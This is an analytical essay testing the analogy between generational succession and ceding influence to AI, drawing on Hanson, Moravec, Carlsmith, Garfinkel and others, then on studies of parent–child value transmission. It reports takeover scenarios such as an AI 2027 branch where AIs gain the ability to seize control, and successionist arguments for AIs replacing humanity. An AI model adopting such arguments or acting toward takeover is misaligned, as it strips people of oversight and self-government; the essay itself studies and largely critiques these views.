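# Generational succession as an analogy for ceding influence to AI

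## What is being compared

Every human society passes its power, property and institutions from older people to younger ones as the older retire and die. This process, called generational succession, gradually removes everyone now alive from control of the world, and hardly anyone calls it a catastrophe. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that if people can accept losing the world to their children, who will run it in ways their parents did not choose, perhaps they should also accept AI succession. In AI succession, AI systems replace humans as the main influence on the future, whether or not humans survive. The economist Robin Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known versions of the argument.

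The comparison also appears in current proposals, including *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which Matthew Adelstein wrote under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AIs could end up making most of society's decisions as undramatically as later generations do, without anyone ever deciding to hand them power. It also argues that a difference in values need not stop anyone from letting AIs decide, because people expect later generations to hold different values and would still oppose freezing today's values to prevent it. The first argument, if correct, establishes only that power can move without a decision. Whether the move is acceptable depends on the second argument, among other things.

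### Three events in one phrase

"Our children will take over" combines three events that can each happen without the others. People have children, younger cohorts take over institutions, and the old lose their say over the future. These are easy to confuse because they tend to happen to the same people in the same few decades. But a childless surgeon can retire and leave the ward to a stranger, and a country with high immigration passes its courts and hospitals partly to people whose parents never lived there. A king who reigns until he is ninety may have grandchildren and still have handed over nothing. A judge who reaches retirement age gives up the bench but can still vote for years. A rich man can keep some say even after his death through a well-drafted trust.

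The phrase "generational succession" sounds warm mostly because it evokes having children, whom parents love, raise and resemble. But institutions pass mostly between strangers. For almost any parent, the people who later run the central bank will be other people's children. So a mother's pleasure at being outdone by her own daughter is rather weak evidence of what she would accept from successors in general.

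AI succession clearly resembles older people losing their influence. It also resembles turnover within institutions if AI systems come to fill the posts and do the work. It resembles having children only if building and training an AI system is relevantly like bearing and raising a child. The argument cannot assume that likeness, because it is much of what the argument has to establish.

### How slowly a generation hands over

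As a rough model of the pace of succession, suppose a country's adults are spread evenly over the ages from 21 to 81, everyone dies at 81, and all adults have equal influence. Each year one-sixtieth of the adults (about 1.7%) die, and the same number of 21-year-olds replace them. The share of today's adults still alive after *t* years is 1 − *t*/60, which is five-sixths after ten years, half after thirty, and zero after sixty.

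Real influence is not equal and tends to collect among older people. If only people aged 51 and over had any, half of them would be gone in fifteen years and all of them in thirty, so turnover would be twice as fast as with equal influence. But anyone who joins them at 51 has already been an adult for thirty years, during which older people could teach, promote, argue with or pass over that person. Families overlap to a similar degree. Someone who has a child at 30 is 51 when the child turns 21, and the two then share thirty years of adult life. In actual populations, people die at every age and birth rates rise and fall, but with any plausible correction for this, turnover would still take decades rather than months.

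AI developers replace their models within months. In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted a draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), and a reader who wanted to know how far people could still control AI used Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 as the current case. By 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) listed a new Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, two new GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI and two new models from Google. At one new model every six months (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic), developers would go through sixty model generations in the time it takes to replace half of the adults in the example.

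That number describes how fast the successors change, which is different from how fast people lose influence to them. An office could go through ten versions of an AI assistant while the same manager approves everything. Fast model turnover matters because people don't have thirty years to learn what one model is like before the next arrives. There are only forecasts, not measurements, of how fast influence itself might pass. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo uses for illustration, AI systems become able to take over the world if they choose to around September 2027, and in one branch they are making nearly all the important decisions ten months later, by July 2028.

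### Losing influence and dying out

People cede influence when they let decisions that shape the future pass to others, by choice or by not resisting. A handover is a deliberate form of this in which humans transfer high-level control to AI. Those who discuss it usually assume that humans survive. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity as the main bearer of civilization, even if humanity ends.

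The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguishes two outlooks in *Handing over humanity*. In the first, a handover, humans live comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decide. In the second, for which Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for "a biological bootloader". According to Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement.

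Set beside these two outcomes, generational succession turns out to match neither.

| | People alive at the start | Humanity | Who makes the large decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational succession | All die | Continues | Later humans |
| Handover | May live on in comfort | Continues | AI systems |
| AI succession with extinction | All die | Ends | AI systems |

In generational succession, every individual dies but humans stay in control. A handover to AI would end that control, though the people alive at the time may live on. Someone whose main fear is their own death could reasonably prefer the handover. Someone who cares that humans govern themselves would lose most of that in a handover, whereas generational succession preserves it. Human extinction would involve the deaths that people mourn in generational succession, without the consolation that humanity continues.

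The slogan that every generation loses control is ambiguous about who loses it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. People born in 1950 are losing control in this sense, but their retirement does not cause humanity to lose it.

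The kind of loss also matters. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales that distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them (domination), by undermining their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or by taking the main role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A pensioner in a decent country suffers something like disenfranchisement as younger people come to decide the future, but keeps a home, an income and legal protection. Supporters of a handover envisage a similar condition for everyone. Bentham's Bulldog would let humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the cosmos. The analogy with retirement is most natural for this limited version, though retirement has never applied to everyone at once.

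Humans could also lose influence while keeping every formal power. Kokotajlo distinguishes handing off trust, which means putting AIs in a position where they could take over if they chose, from handing off decisions, which means that AIs make the choices in practice. In the illustration, a child king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict the kingdom's next war should study his Grand Vizier. A child king normally grows up and dismisses the vizier, but humans would not outgrow their dependence on far more capable AIs.

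One commenter on the draft found "handing off trust" too vague because it fits much of ordinary society. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, but nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. Older people likewise depend on younger people who could stop paying their pensions. Law and habit partly protect them, and so does younger people's expectation of growing old themselves, a motive with no obvious counterpart in AI systems.

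A reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, raised a different doubt, arguing that most people already have almost no say over the biggest questions, so it matters a great deal whether "disempowerment" means losing agency over one's own life or the end of collective human control. A well-run handover might change little in the daily life of a farm labourer with no political connections, but it would still remove the chance for such labourers to organise and win a say, as labourers have before.

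Views on ceding influence to AI range from enthusiasm to horror. Successionists, who want AI to inherit the world, are not confined to the fringe. Sigal Samuel met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a successionist gathering, which she described for Vox in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group who also want posthumans to replace the human species, but want those posthumans to be transformed humans, with minds merged with machines or uploaded to them. Supporters of a handover want humans to live well while AIs make the decisions. Teslo's personal estimate is that they make up 30–40% of the AI safety community. Williams (2026) cites this figure in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, while noting how unpopular the idea is with the public.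 Others, including Teslo, want humans to stay in charge, and by late 2026 people were openly disputing which AI company leaders belonged in that camp. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that this camp has a workable plan other than not building superintelligent AI.

### How to test the analogy

Someone arguing from analogy claims that a new case is acceptable because it is like a familiar case that is acceptable. Any two things are alike in some respects, so the argument depends on a further premise, that the two cases share whatever makes the familiar one acceptable. People often leave such premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the premises behind opinions about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. By their count, speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements implicit, compared with about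 9% of their claims about present facts.

To bring the premise into the open, one can list the features of the familiar case that might affect the moral verdict, vary them one at a time, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the next step is to check whether the new case has that feature. For example, Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to AI with representative democracy, in which voters hand power to the people they elect. Voters can later take that power back. If the winners served for life and nobody could dismiss them, most people would stop finding the arrangement acceptable. So the comparison supports a handover only if humans could reverse it, and people who discuss handovers haven't settled whether they could. An August 2026 post, *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, argues that AIs might well hand decisions back and that humans should therefore keep their own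 institutions running. A commenter replied that institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose the skill to use them. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discussed whether humans should be able to reverse a handover at all.

If the analogy fails a test, it gives AI succession no support on that point, but some other argument still might. The main argument Bentham's Bulldog makes, that AIs could be wiser, more virtuous and faster decision-makers than people, does not depend on comparing AIs to children.

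For generational succession there are five main candidates for the feature that does the work:

- The young hold many of the values of the old because the old passed them on.
- Birth, upbringing or a shared way of life ties the young to the old closely enough to make them descendants and not merely replacements.
- Death makes some succession necessary, since nobody can hold on to the world for good.
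- The old consent to the transfer, or at least have had ways to object to it and to shape its terms.
- The young have a right to govern themselves, and the old would wrong them by refusing to let go.

If a country's next generation consisted entirely of adopted children raised by local people, few would say that the country had lost its posterity, which suggests that descent by birth matters less than it first appears. If a conqueror took the children away and raised them to despise everything their parents cared about, nearly everyone would call that a disaster, but this example both changes the children's values and introduces force. If the same children came to the same opinions by themselves, through reading and argument, their parents might be heartbroken, but most people would no longer say that anyone had wronged them. The use of force evidently accounts for a good part of the objection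 to what the conqueror did.

The verdict is less clear if we remove death. If nobody aged, it is not obvious that a competent three-hundred-year-old official should have to give up the job to a forty-year-old newcomer, and people who agree about adoption and conquest may well disagree here. The features may also compensate for one another, so that succession stays acceptable when any one is missing but not when several are. Changing one feature at a time would not reveal this, and AI succession might lack several at once.

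## The argument that every generation loses control

The people who made this argument famous did not all mean the same thing by calling machines our children, a phrase that comes from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). On Moravec's account, people inherit culture as well as genes. Their distant ancestors had almost nothing but genes to pass on, but humans have since built up an enormous stock of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. People are still needed to maintain it, but machines do more of the work each year, and Moravec expected them eventually to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, without the need for human bodies.

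Moravec wrote that young machines need "parental care", but he also described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which implies a seizure of power. He also thought that ordinary succession preserves rather little, since a person's genes usually survive in children and relatives while much of what the person learned dies. In his 1994 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that robots would surpass humanity in mind and body in about fifty years, after four generations of roughly a decade each.

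The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, borrowed Moravec's phrase but argued for it differently. He expected people to replace their worn-out organs, then attach devices to their brains, and finally replace every part of the brain, becoming machines themselves. So he saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us". In this scenario, some of the heirs are the parents themselves, much altered, and the comparison with retirement hardly applies. But Minsky also imagined people designing new minds that think a million times faster than humans, and he asked who should decide what such minds are like. He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, but as our children, and that it is our job to make sure the long work of evolution is not wasted.

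Hanson (2016) asked in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* how people alive today can affect a future in which robots do nearly all the work. He compared them to someone standing in a river who wants to affect a friend miles downstream. Splashing achieves nothing, and even a dam holds the water back only until it overflows. He argued that most attempts to change the distant future fade in the same way. The main exception is having children who go on to have children. Living things have relied on this for billions of years, so Hanson inferred that it works comparatively well.

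Hanson then compared two possible heirs to humanity: ordinary robots, which engineers design, and brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular people's scanned brains. An em would remember a human past and fit into human jobs, so people could influence ems much as they influence children. If ordinary robots replaced humans directly, the change would be more jarring and would probably destroy more of what people had built. Hanson expected ems within roughly a century and thought ordinary robots would need two to four centuries to take over almost all jobs. Ordinary AI is arriving first, which by his analysis would leave less of present-day humanity in the future.

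By 2023, in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson was calling human-level AIs "literally our descendants", without mentioning emulation. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of the person code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and argues that most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says developers are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and that AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on.

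Hanson argues against fearing such heirs by imagining someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth. This person argues that because space is much bigger than Earth, space people would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson replies that nobody belongs to the space side yet. Everyone's descendants are still on Earth, and some of them could go. Once both groups exist, it might make sense for each to favour its own, but today it makes no sense to favour one kind of descendant over another. He says AIs are likewise descendants, who will spread through the space of possible minds.

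### Hanson's later alarm about drift

Hanson is calm about strange descendants because he thinks value drift has already been enormous and would continue without AI. Value drift is change in values over time that earlier holders did not choose and might not endorse on reflection. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson made this case to the AI researcher Katja Grace and to Zvi Mowshowitz. Hanson told Mowshowitz that ancient people would disapprove of us for dropping their gods, talking back to authority and caring more about romance than about family. He thinks such attitudes changed mostly because circumstances did, not because of argument. Our ancestors took the risk that we would forget what they cared about, and he thinks it neither feasible nor fair to avoid the same risk by controlling our own descendants.

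Hanson has since come to fear cultural drift. In a 2024 talk, which *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises, he predicted "hell to pay". He explained why in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan. Cultures evolve somewhat as species do. Those whose customs suit their circumstances grow and attract imitators, and the others shrink or disappear. This process keeps customs workable only if there are many cultures, failure hurts, circumstances change slowly, and cultures do not change much at random.

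Hanson thinks the world of 1700 met all these conditions. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of around a thousand people each, who lived close to famine and tried to do things as they always had. The world economy took about a thousand years to double. Nation-building then reduced these cultures to one or two hundred, and over the past century the world's elites have merged into nearly a single culture. With so few cultures left, and less famine and war to weed out mistakes, a harmful trend can continue unchecked. Hanson sees falling birth rates as one such trend and expects innovation to slow to a halt if populations shrink.

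This does not flatly contradict what he said before, because he fears customs that no longer help their holders survive, not customs he would find strange. In Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a podcast interview, Hanson warned that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present order, and he has written that human-level AI, if it comes before civilization falls, makes him a bit more hopeful. But he also wants to save cherished parts of our culture from successor civilizations that would discard them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reproduces a passage in which he describes feeling "betrayed and adrift". Hanson did the most to present drift as a reason for letting go, but he now wants some say over what our successors value.

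### Parity: no generation ever had control

Discussions of AI succession tend to mix several arguments together. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a superintelligence wasn't his preferred outcome but that he could see no other. That is an argument from inevitability, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton also makes, and it could be sound even if the comparison with children were hopeless. The comparison itself supports three arguments that need different premises. In the simplest, AI would take away nothing that humanity has ever had:

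1. To control the future is to choose what later societies will be like.
2. No generation has ever chosen that.
3. Nobody can lose what they never had.
4. So humanity would not lose control of the future by ceding influence to AI.

History supports premise 2 well. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, widespread slavery and more disease should follow. Nobody meaningfully chose the modern world either. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition or random drift remains strong, though he allows that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

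Garfinkel's argument leaves room for worry, but he wanted people to state their worry more exactly, and he suggested some ways to do so. One is that even the most powerful humans might end up with unusually little influence over their own lives. In the world of *The Matrix*, he notes, people may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but far less over themselves. Future people might also be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating well and then making some things permanent. Any of these could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended. Garfinkel compares the missed opportunity to the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which had much more to do with politics than with engineering.

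In the replies to his post, Garfinkel distinguished having less freedom to choose an outcome from getting a worse outcome. Hunter-gatherers had little say over the arrival of farming, and we may have no more say over what AI brings. He thinks AI could nevertheless turn out much worse by our values than farming did by theirs. So the parity argument could be sound and still give no reason to think that nothing of value is at stake.

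Premise 3 of the argument isn't sound, though, because it leaves out potential. One commenter replied to Garfinkel that misaligned AI might destroy humanity's potential to control its future, and that this potential could exist even if humanity had never used it. A three-year-old has never run her own life, but an injury that left her permanently unable to do so would take something enormous from her. Another commenter suggested that AI's arrival may be humanity's first and last opportunity to take control, which would make missing it much worse.

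The strength of this reply depends on whether the potential is real and what people would do with it. Garfinkel observes that missing the opportunity is bad only if the people who took it would choose a better future than the default one. They might instead become what C. S. Lewis called "conditioners" and produce value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. But that objection applies to using the potential badly and doesn't justify destroying it.

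Premise 1 also sets too high a standard for control. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably meeting goals, and only attainable ones. By that definition, people have often had some control over their towns, laws and working lives, even though no one controlled the whole of history. Ancestors had at least the influence Hanson describes in his river example, since they filled the world with people like themselves.

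Past generations also had leverage, because their societies could not run without people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have stayed reasonably aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. No one directed the move from farms to factories, but factory owners still needed workers, and governments still needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, that need goes away. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson himself expects wages to fall well below what humans need to live on once AIs can replace almost all human labour, and he advises people to insure against losing their jobs.

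### Kinship: AIs are our descendants

Hanson's 2023 essay does not need the claim that nobody ever had control. He argues that the successors are family:

1. A person's descendants are whoever carries on the parts of that person that code for behaviour.
2. In humans, those parts are now mostly cultural.
3. AIs will carry on much of human culture and pass it to the AIs that they help to build.
4. So AIs are our descendants.
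5. People should favour their descendants, even very strange ones.
6. So people should not resist AI succession merely because AIs are strange.

Premise 1 relies on a circular definition. Hanson defines genes as whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and that person's descendants, so we have to know who the descendants are before we can identify the genes. The definition therefore can't settle whether AIs are descendants. If we drop the circular part and count anyone who takes up a person's culture, a person could have an enormous number of descendants. A missionary may give a village its songs, its laws and its idea of marriage, but few people would call the villagers' grandchildren the missionary's descendants in the sense that makes parents glad to leave them the farm. Similarly, extending the word "descendant" to AIs doesn't automatically extend to them the attitudes people have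 toward descendants in the usual sense.

The example of Earth and space has a similar weakness. Hanson concedes in passing that hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. This exception is minor in the example, because most families could send someone, but it covers nearly everyone in the case of AI. Unless emulation or something like it becomes available, no one's children can move into the space of possible minds as they could move to Mars, so the new territory goes to minds that a few companies build. Hanson can reply that these minds are everybody's descendants too, but that assumes the conclusion he set out to prove.

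Grace raised a further doubt about premise 3 in the conversation that Lantz paraphrases. Hanson had argued that expansion benefits both sides of every existing disagreement. In his view, if some people prefer *Star Trek* and others *Star Wars*, letting minds spread gives both groups more room, because AIs will take up our quarrels and really care about them. Grace answered that the minds might change so much as they spread that they would no longer care about either, and that ChatGPT could briefly pretend to care. No definition of "descendant" can settle this dispute, because it depends on what AI systems in fact take from the people who train them.

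Premise 5 would need a defence even if AIs were our descendants. Hanson defends it by appealing to what natural selection favours, but that is a claim about how instincts spread, and nobody is obliged to want what spreads. Parents forgive their children a great deal of strangeness. But a mother who learned that her son planned to burn down the town would try to stop him, while still recognising him as her son.

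### Consistency: strange humans and strange machines

Someone could give up the claim of kinship and still argue that people apply a double standard:

1. Without AI, human descendants would come to hold values as strange to us as an AI's would be.
2. We would accept those humans as our successors.
3. Nothing else about AIs justifies treating them differently.
4. So we should accept AIs as our successors too.

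Hanson uses this argument to charge people who fear AI with prejudice. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also for Quillette, he asked why people are so willing to "other" AIs, and suggested that some recoil from the idea of a metal mind and that part of the fear is fear of change. His *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that anyone who assumes AIs will be far less aligned with us than future humans must also believe that human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster. He invites readers to ask how sure they are of that.

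The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the charge in a 2024 series of essays on otherness and control. As he reconstructs it, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims, partly because he expects AIs to be more like us than the worriers do and partly because he expects future humans to be less like us. If Hanson is right, the extra fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

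Carlsmith finds the claim about AIs under-argued. Companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but it doesn't follow that the AIs will have values relevantly like ours. The laws and incentives that now protect people from violence may also stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. This also counts against premise 3, because a difference in power can justify fear even when two successors have equally strange values.

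The evidence on how much human values and culture drift is mixed. Hanson sees no obvious limit to how much human culture can change. Someone who replied to Garfinkel doubted that human values 150,000 years ago differed so much from ours on any absolute scale. Garfinkel thinks that technology and economics drove most long-run social change, and that without them human society would have changed less than half as much between 10,000 BC and AD 1000. He also thinks human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share those biases. Hanson grants that AIs could in principle have any values, but expects them to take on roles close to human ones.

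Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilization that held the values of China in 2000 BC, and thought the same of most past human cultures. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that some "strange" values are much less alien to us than others. A society can differ from ours about marriage, gods and honour and still have much that we would recognise as good. Drift of that sort would not make human descendants as alien as an AI could be, so the fact that values change is not nearly enough to support premise 1.

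Carlsmith's main reply grants Hanson's forecast. If human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants made a world that we would find horrifying or worthless even after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human values more, but no new reason to be relaxed about AI. Consistency doesn't determine which of the two attitudes should change, so someone who thinks the two cases are alike can be consistent by rejecting premise 2. People who say they would accept any human future may be imagining only mild changes, such as grandchildren who like unfamiliar music.

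Carlsmith shares some of the discomfort people feel about steering. But steering can leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, so it need not fix today's opinions for ever. It need not involve brainwashing either. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. This doesn't tamper with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith grants that the example fits present-day AI training less well, because developers do not simply bring a finished mind into being. The worry about brainwashing is therefore much stronger there.

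Hanson also appeals to history, noting that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not manage to make us more like them. Carlsmith points out that this proves nothing, because almost anyone will be glad that nobody arranged for people with different values to exist instead. If we carelessly set in motion a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. Their gladness would come from the values we should have prevented, so it could not justify our carelessness.

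The better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it is wrong and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, the Greeks did well to leave later people free to form their own values, because those people learned something the Greeks would have wanted to know.

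Hanson can't easily tell that story, since he holds that reasoning played little part in changing values. If he is right, the Greeks might still be appalled by us after full reflection. Their failure to control us would then have been lucky for us and a loss for them, and we would be in the same position with our descendants. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how appalled they would be. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks that most people from the past would come to agree with us about slavery. But the more often ancestors would approve on reflection, the less history resembles the blind drift that the consistency argument needs. AI successors would then also need to develop values that we would endorse on reflection.

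The consistency argument works better against one reason for fearing AI, the idea that value is fragile. *An Even Deeper Atheism*, by Carlsmith, considers this idea, whose best-known defender is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that a being with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless universe if it had enough power and pursued those values hard enough. In its general form, the idea doesn't specify how large a difference in values must be to ruin the future, so differences between humans could be enough. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people have perfect experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky gives as an example of a future gone wrong. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness agree about most ordinary questions with those who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, the happiness-maximisers would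 fill the universe with bliss, while the suffering-minimisers would prefer it empty.

If an heir's values must match one's own exactly, other people's children are hardly safer heirs than AIs, and even one's own children might read a book that changes their values. Carlsmith concludes that this standard is extreme, not that everyone should distrust everyone. The standard is based on what would happen if one agent could rearrange all matter as it liked. People have never needed exactly matching values to live together, partly because checks and balances keep any of them from having that much power.

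A commenter on the essay made a similar point about population growth. Every new person dilutes the power of those already alive and brings slightly different values, but it would be odd to think oneself worse off among eight billion people than among 800 million. If an argument for fearing AI applies equally to ordinary births, the argument is flawed. The commenter added that the case would be different for AIs that were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture, or inclined to band together against humans.

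Carlsmith also warns against taking too much comfort in a balance of power. A world of many competing AIs has no dictator, but the competition won't protect future generations of humans if none of the AIs cares about humans and humans have nothing to bargain with. Humans are born helpless and gain power over decades, among older people who can still outvote them. A new AI system may not start out so weak.

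## How much parents' values reach their children

Many people find generational succession tolerable because they expect value inheritance, meaning that the young will run the world partly by values the old passed on to them. Researchers test this by asking parents and their own children the same questions and comparing the answers, usually as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means that a parent's answer doesn't help predict the child's, and a correlation of 1 means that the differences among the parents reappear exactly among the children.

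The best-known study began in the spring of 1965, when the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed 1,669 final-year students at 97 American high schools, along with at least one parent of 94% of the students. Jennings and Niemi presented results at a conference in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values* (1966) and published a revised version as *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968). Of the political attitudes they measured, party loyalty passed most reliably from parent to child. About 59% of students matched their parent as Democrat, Republican or independent, and only about 7% favored the rival party. The correlation between students' and parents' party loyalty was 0.47 on a rank-based measure and 0.59 on the ordinary one.

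The rank-based correlation was lower on particular issues: 0.34 on whether the federal government should integrate schools, 0.29 on school prayer, 0.13 on letting an elected Communist take office, and 0.05 on letting someone give a speech against churches and religion. For political cynicism, a general distrust of government, the correlation was 0.12, though Jennings and Niemi had reason to expect a higher one. Earlier research suggested that children pick up their basic feelings about authority at home, before school has much effect.

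Religion showed a similar split. About 74% of students shared their parent's denomination, but the correlation between their views on how literally to take the Bible was only 0.30. Jennings and Niemi attribute parents' success in passing on denomination to how families practise religion. A child usually attends the same church often and for years, with relatives who set an example, and few outsiders compete for the child's membership. Families are reminded of party loyalty mainly at elections, and they may never discuss free speech for atheists.

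So families were best at passing on church and party membership. A student could keep both while disagreeing with a parent about much of what the church or party stood for. Shared membership is therefore weaker evidence of shared values than it seems.

But these figures probably understate the resemblance somewhat. Some people answer survey questions carelessly or have no settled opinion, and such random error pulls correlations towards zero. The students were also still in their teens. Johnson, Mortimer and Heckhausen (2020) compared adults' work values (what they want from a job) with the values their parents had reported more than two decades earlier, and found the closest match when the children were in their late thirties. The match was also closer among children whose careers were uncertain or changing. Perhaps people fall back on a parent's attitude when they face the kind of problem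 the parent faced.

### Newer samples and broader values

*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian survey, found much the same ranking of traits. Students at the University of Western Australia filled in a questionnaire and sent it on to their parents, grandparents and two close friends, and the analysis covered 5,183 people. The average correlation between student and parent was 0.59 for religiosity, 0.31 for politics, 0.30 for environmentalism and 0.23 for health habits, but only about 0.1 for music and reading. In 1982, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had found 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics among American students. The figures for these two traits barely differ, despite a gap of forty years and a different continent. However, university students are not typical of the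 population, and those who can get their relatives to fill in a survey may come from unusually close families.

Students also resembled their friends, with correlations of 0.41 for religiosity and 0.24 for politics. When Tamariz and colleagues included parents and friends in the same statistical model, both predicted students' answers about equally well for most traits, and parents were clearly the better predictor only for religiosity. Some of the resemblance between friends must come from people choosing friends who already think like them, so this doesn't show that friends have as much influence as parents.

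Economists have studied attitudes further from politics. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) used a German household survey that included 3,751 children, who were 25 years old on average, and both of their parents. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and in a separate experiment these ratings had predicted how people gambled with real money. If one parent's rating was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the child's was about 0.16 of a standard deviation higher. If both parents' ratings were that much higher, the child's was higher by about 0.32 of a standard deviation, roughly the difference that being 15 years younger makes.

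The resemblance extended to particular kinds of risk. Parents who were bolder about driving than about money tended to have children with the same pattern, so a shared habit of giving high ratings cannot explain it. The resemblance also held among the 40% of children who had left home. But at 0.32 of a standard deviation, it is weak enough that many bold parents could have cautious children.

The lowest figures come from a study of basic values, which are broad life goals such as benevolence, security, tradition and power. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten that people in many countries recognise but rank differently. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, measured eight of them in German twins aged 7 to 11 and in their parents. Most parent–child correlations were between 0.05 and 0.20. Children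 of that age may not have firm priorities yet, but the result fits the pattern from 1965, in which parents passed on general outlooks less well than particular loyalties.

### Genes and upbringing

Even a high correlation between parents' and children's values would not show that the children learned their values from their parents. In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, the political scientist Pete Hatemi complains that researchers have treated the correlation as proof of transmission. Shared genes, and often a shared neighbourhood and social class, could also make their values similar. Children also influence their parents, as when a teenager talks hers into recycling.

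Researchers can separate some of these causes by studying twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are much more alike in some value than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason. In the German study, the correlation for benevolence was 0.50 between identical twins and 0.17 between same-sex fraternal twins. Kandler and colleagues also had the parents' answers, so they could estimate whether parents' values affected children apart from genes.

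On average, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and the non-genetic effect of parents' values for about 1%. Influences that twins in the same home did not share, plus measurement error, accounted for 65%. After a correction for measurement error, the genetic share rose to 37% and the parental share stayed at 1%.

Critics of twin studies object that people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make genes look more important than they are. Kandler and colleagues add that parents choose a home and a social circle that suit their values, and these may shape their children too. They also caution that two siblings may respond differently to the same parent's example, one copying it and the other reacting against it. The method would then count the parent's influence as something the twins did not share.

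Age also seems to matter. According to *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009), family and other shared surroundings have an important influence on political attitudes in adolescence. Among people in their early twenties who have left home, a sizeable genetic influence appears and then stays stable through adult life. The close match in work values between people in their late thirties and their parents could therefore be partly genetic, and not only a late return to what their parents taught them.

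The German data on risk and trust suggest a larger role for upbringing. A mother's trust in other people predicted her child's trust better than the father's did, and firstborn children resembled their parents in attitudes to risk more than younger siblings did. Genes do not easily explain either result, since a child gets about half of its genes from each parent whatever its birth order. Dohmen and colleagues conclude in the version published in 2012 that socialization is important in transmitting these attitudes. The two German studies measured different things at different ages, so both could be right.

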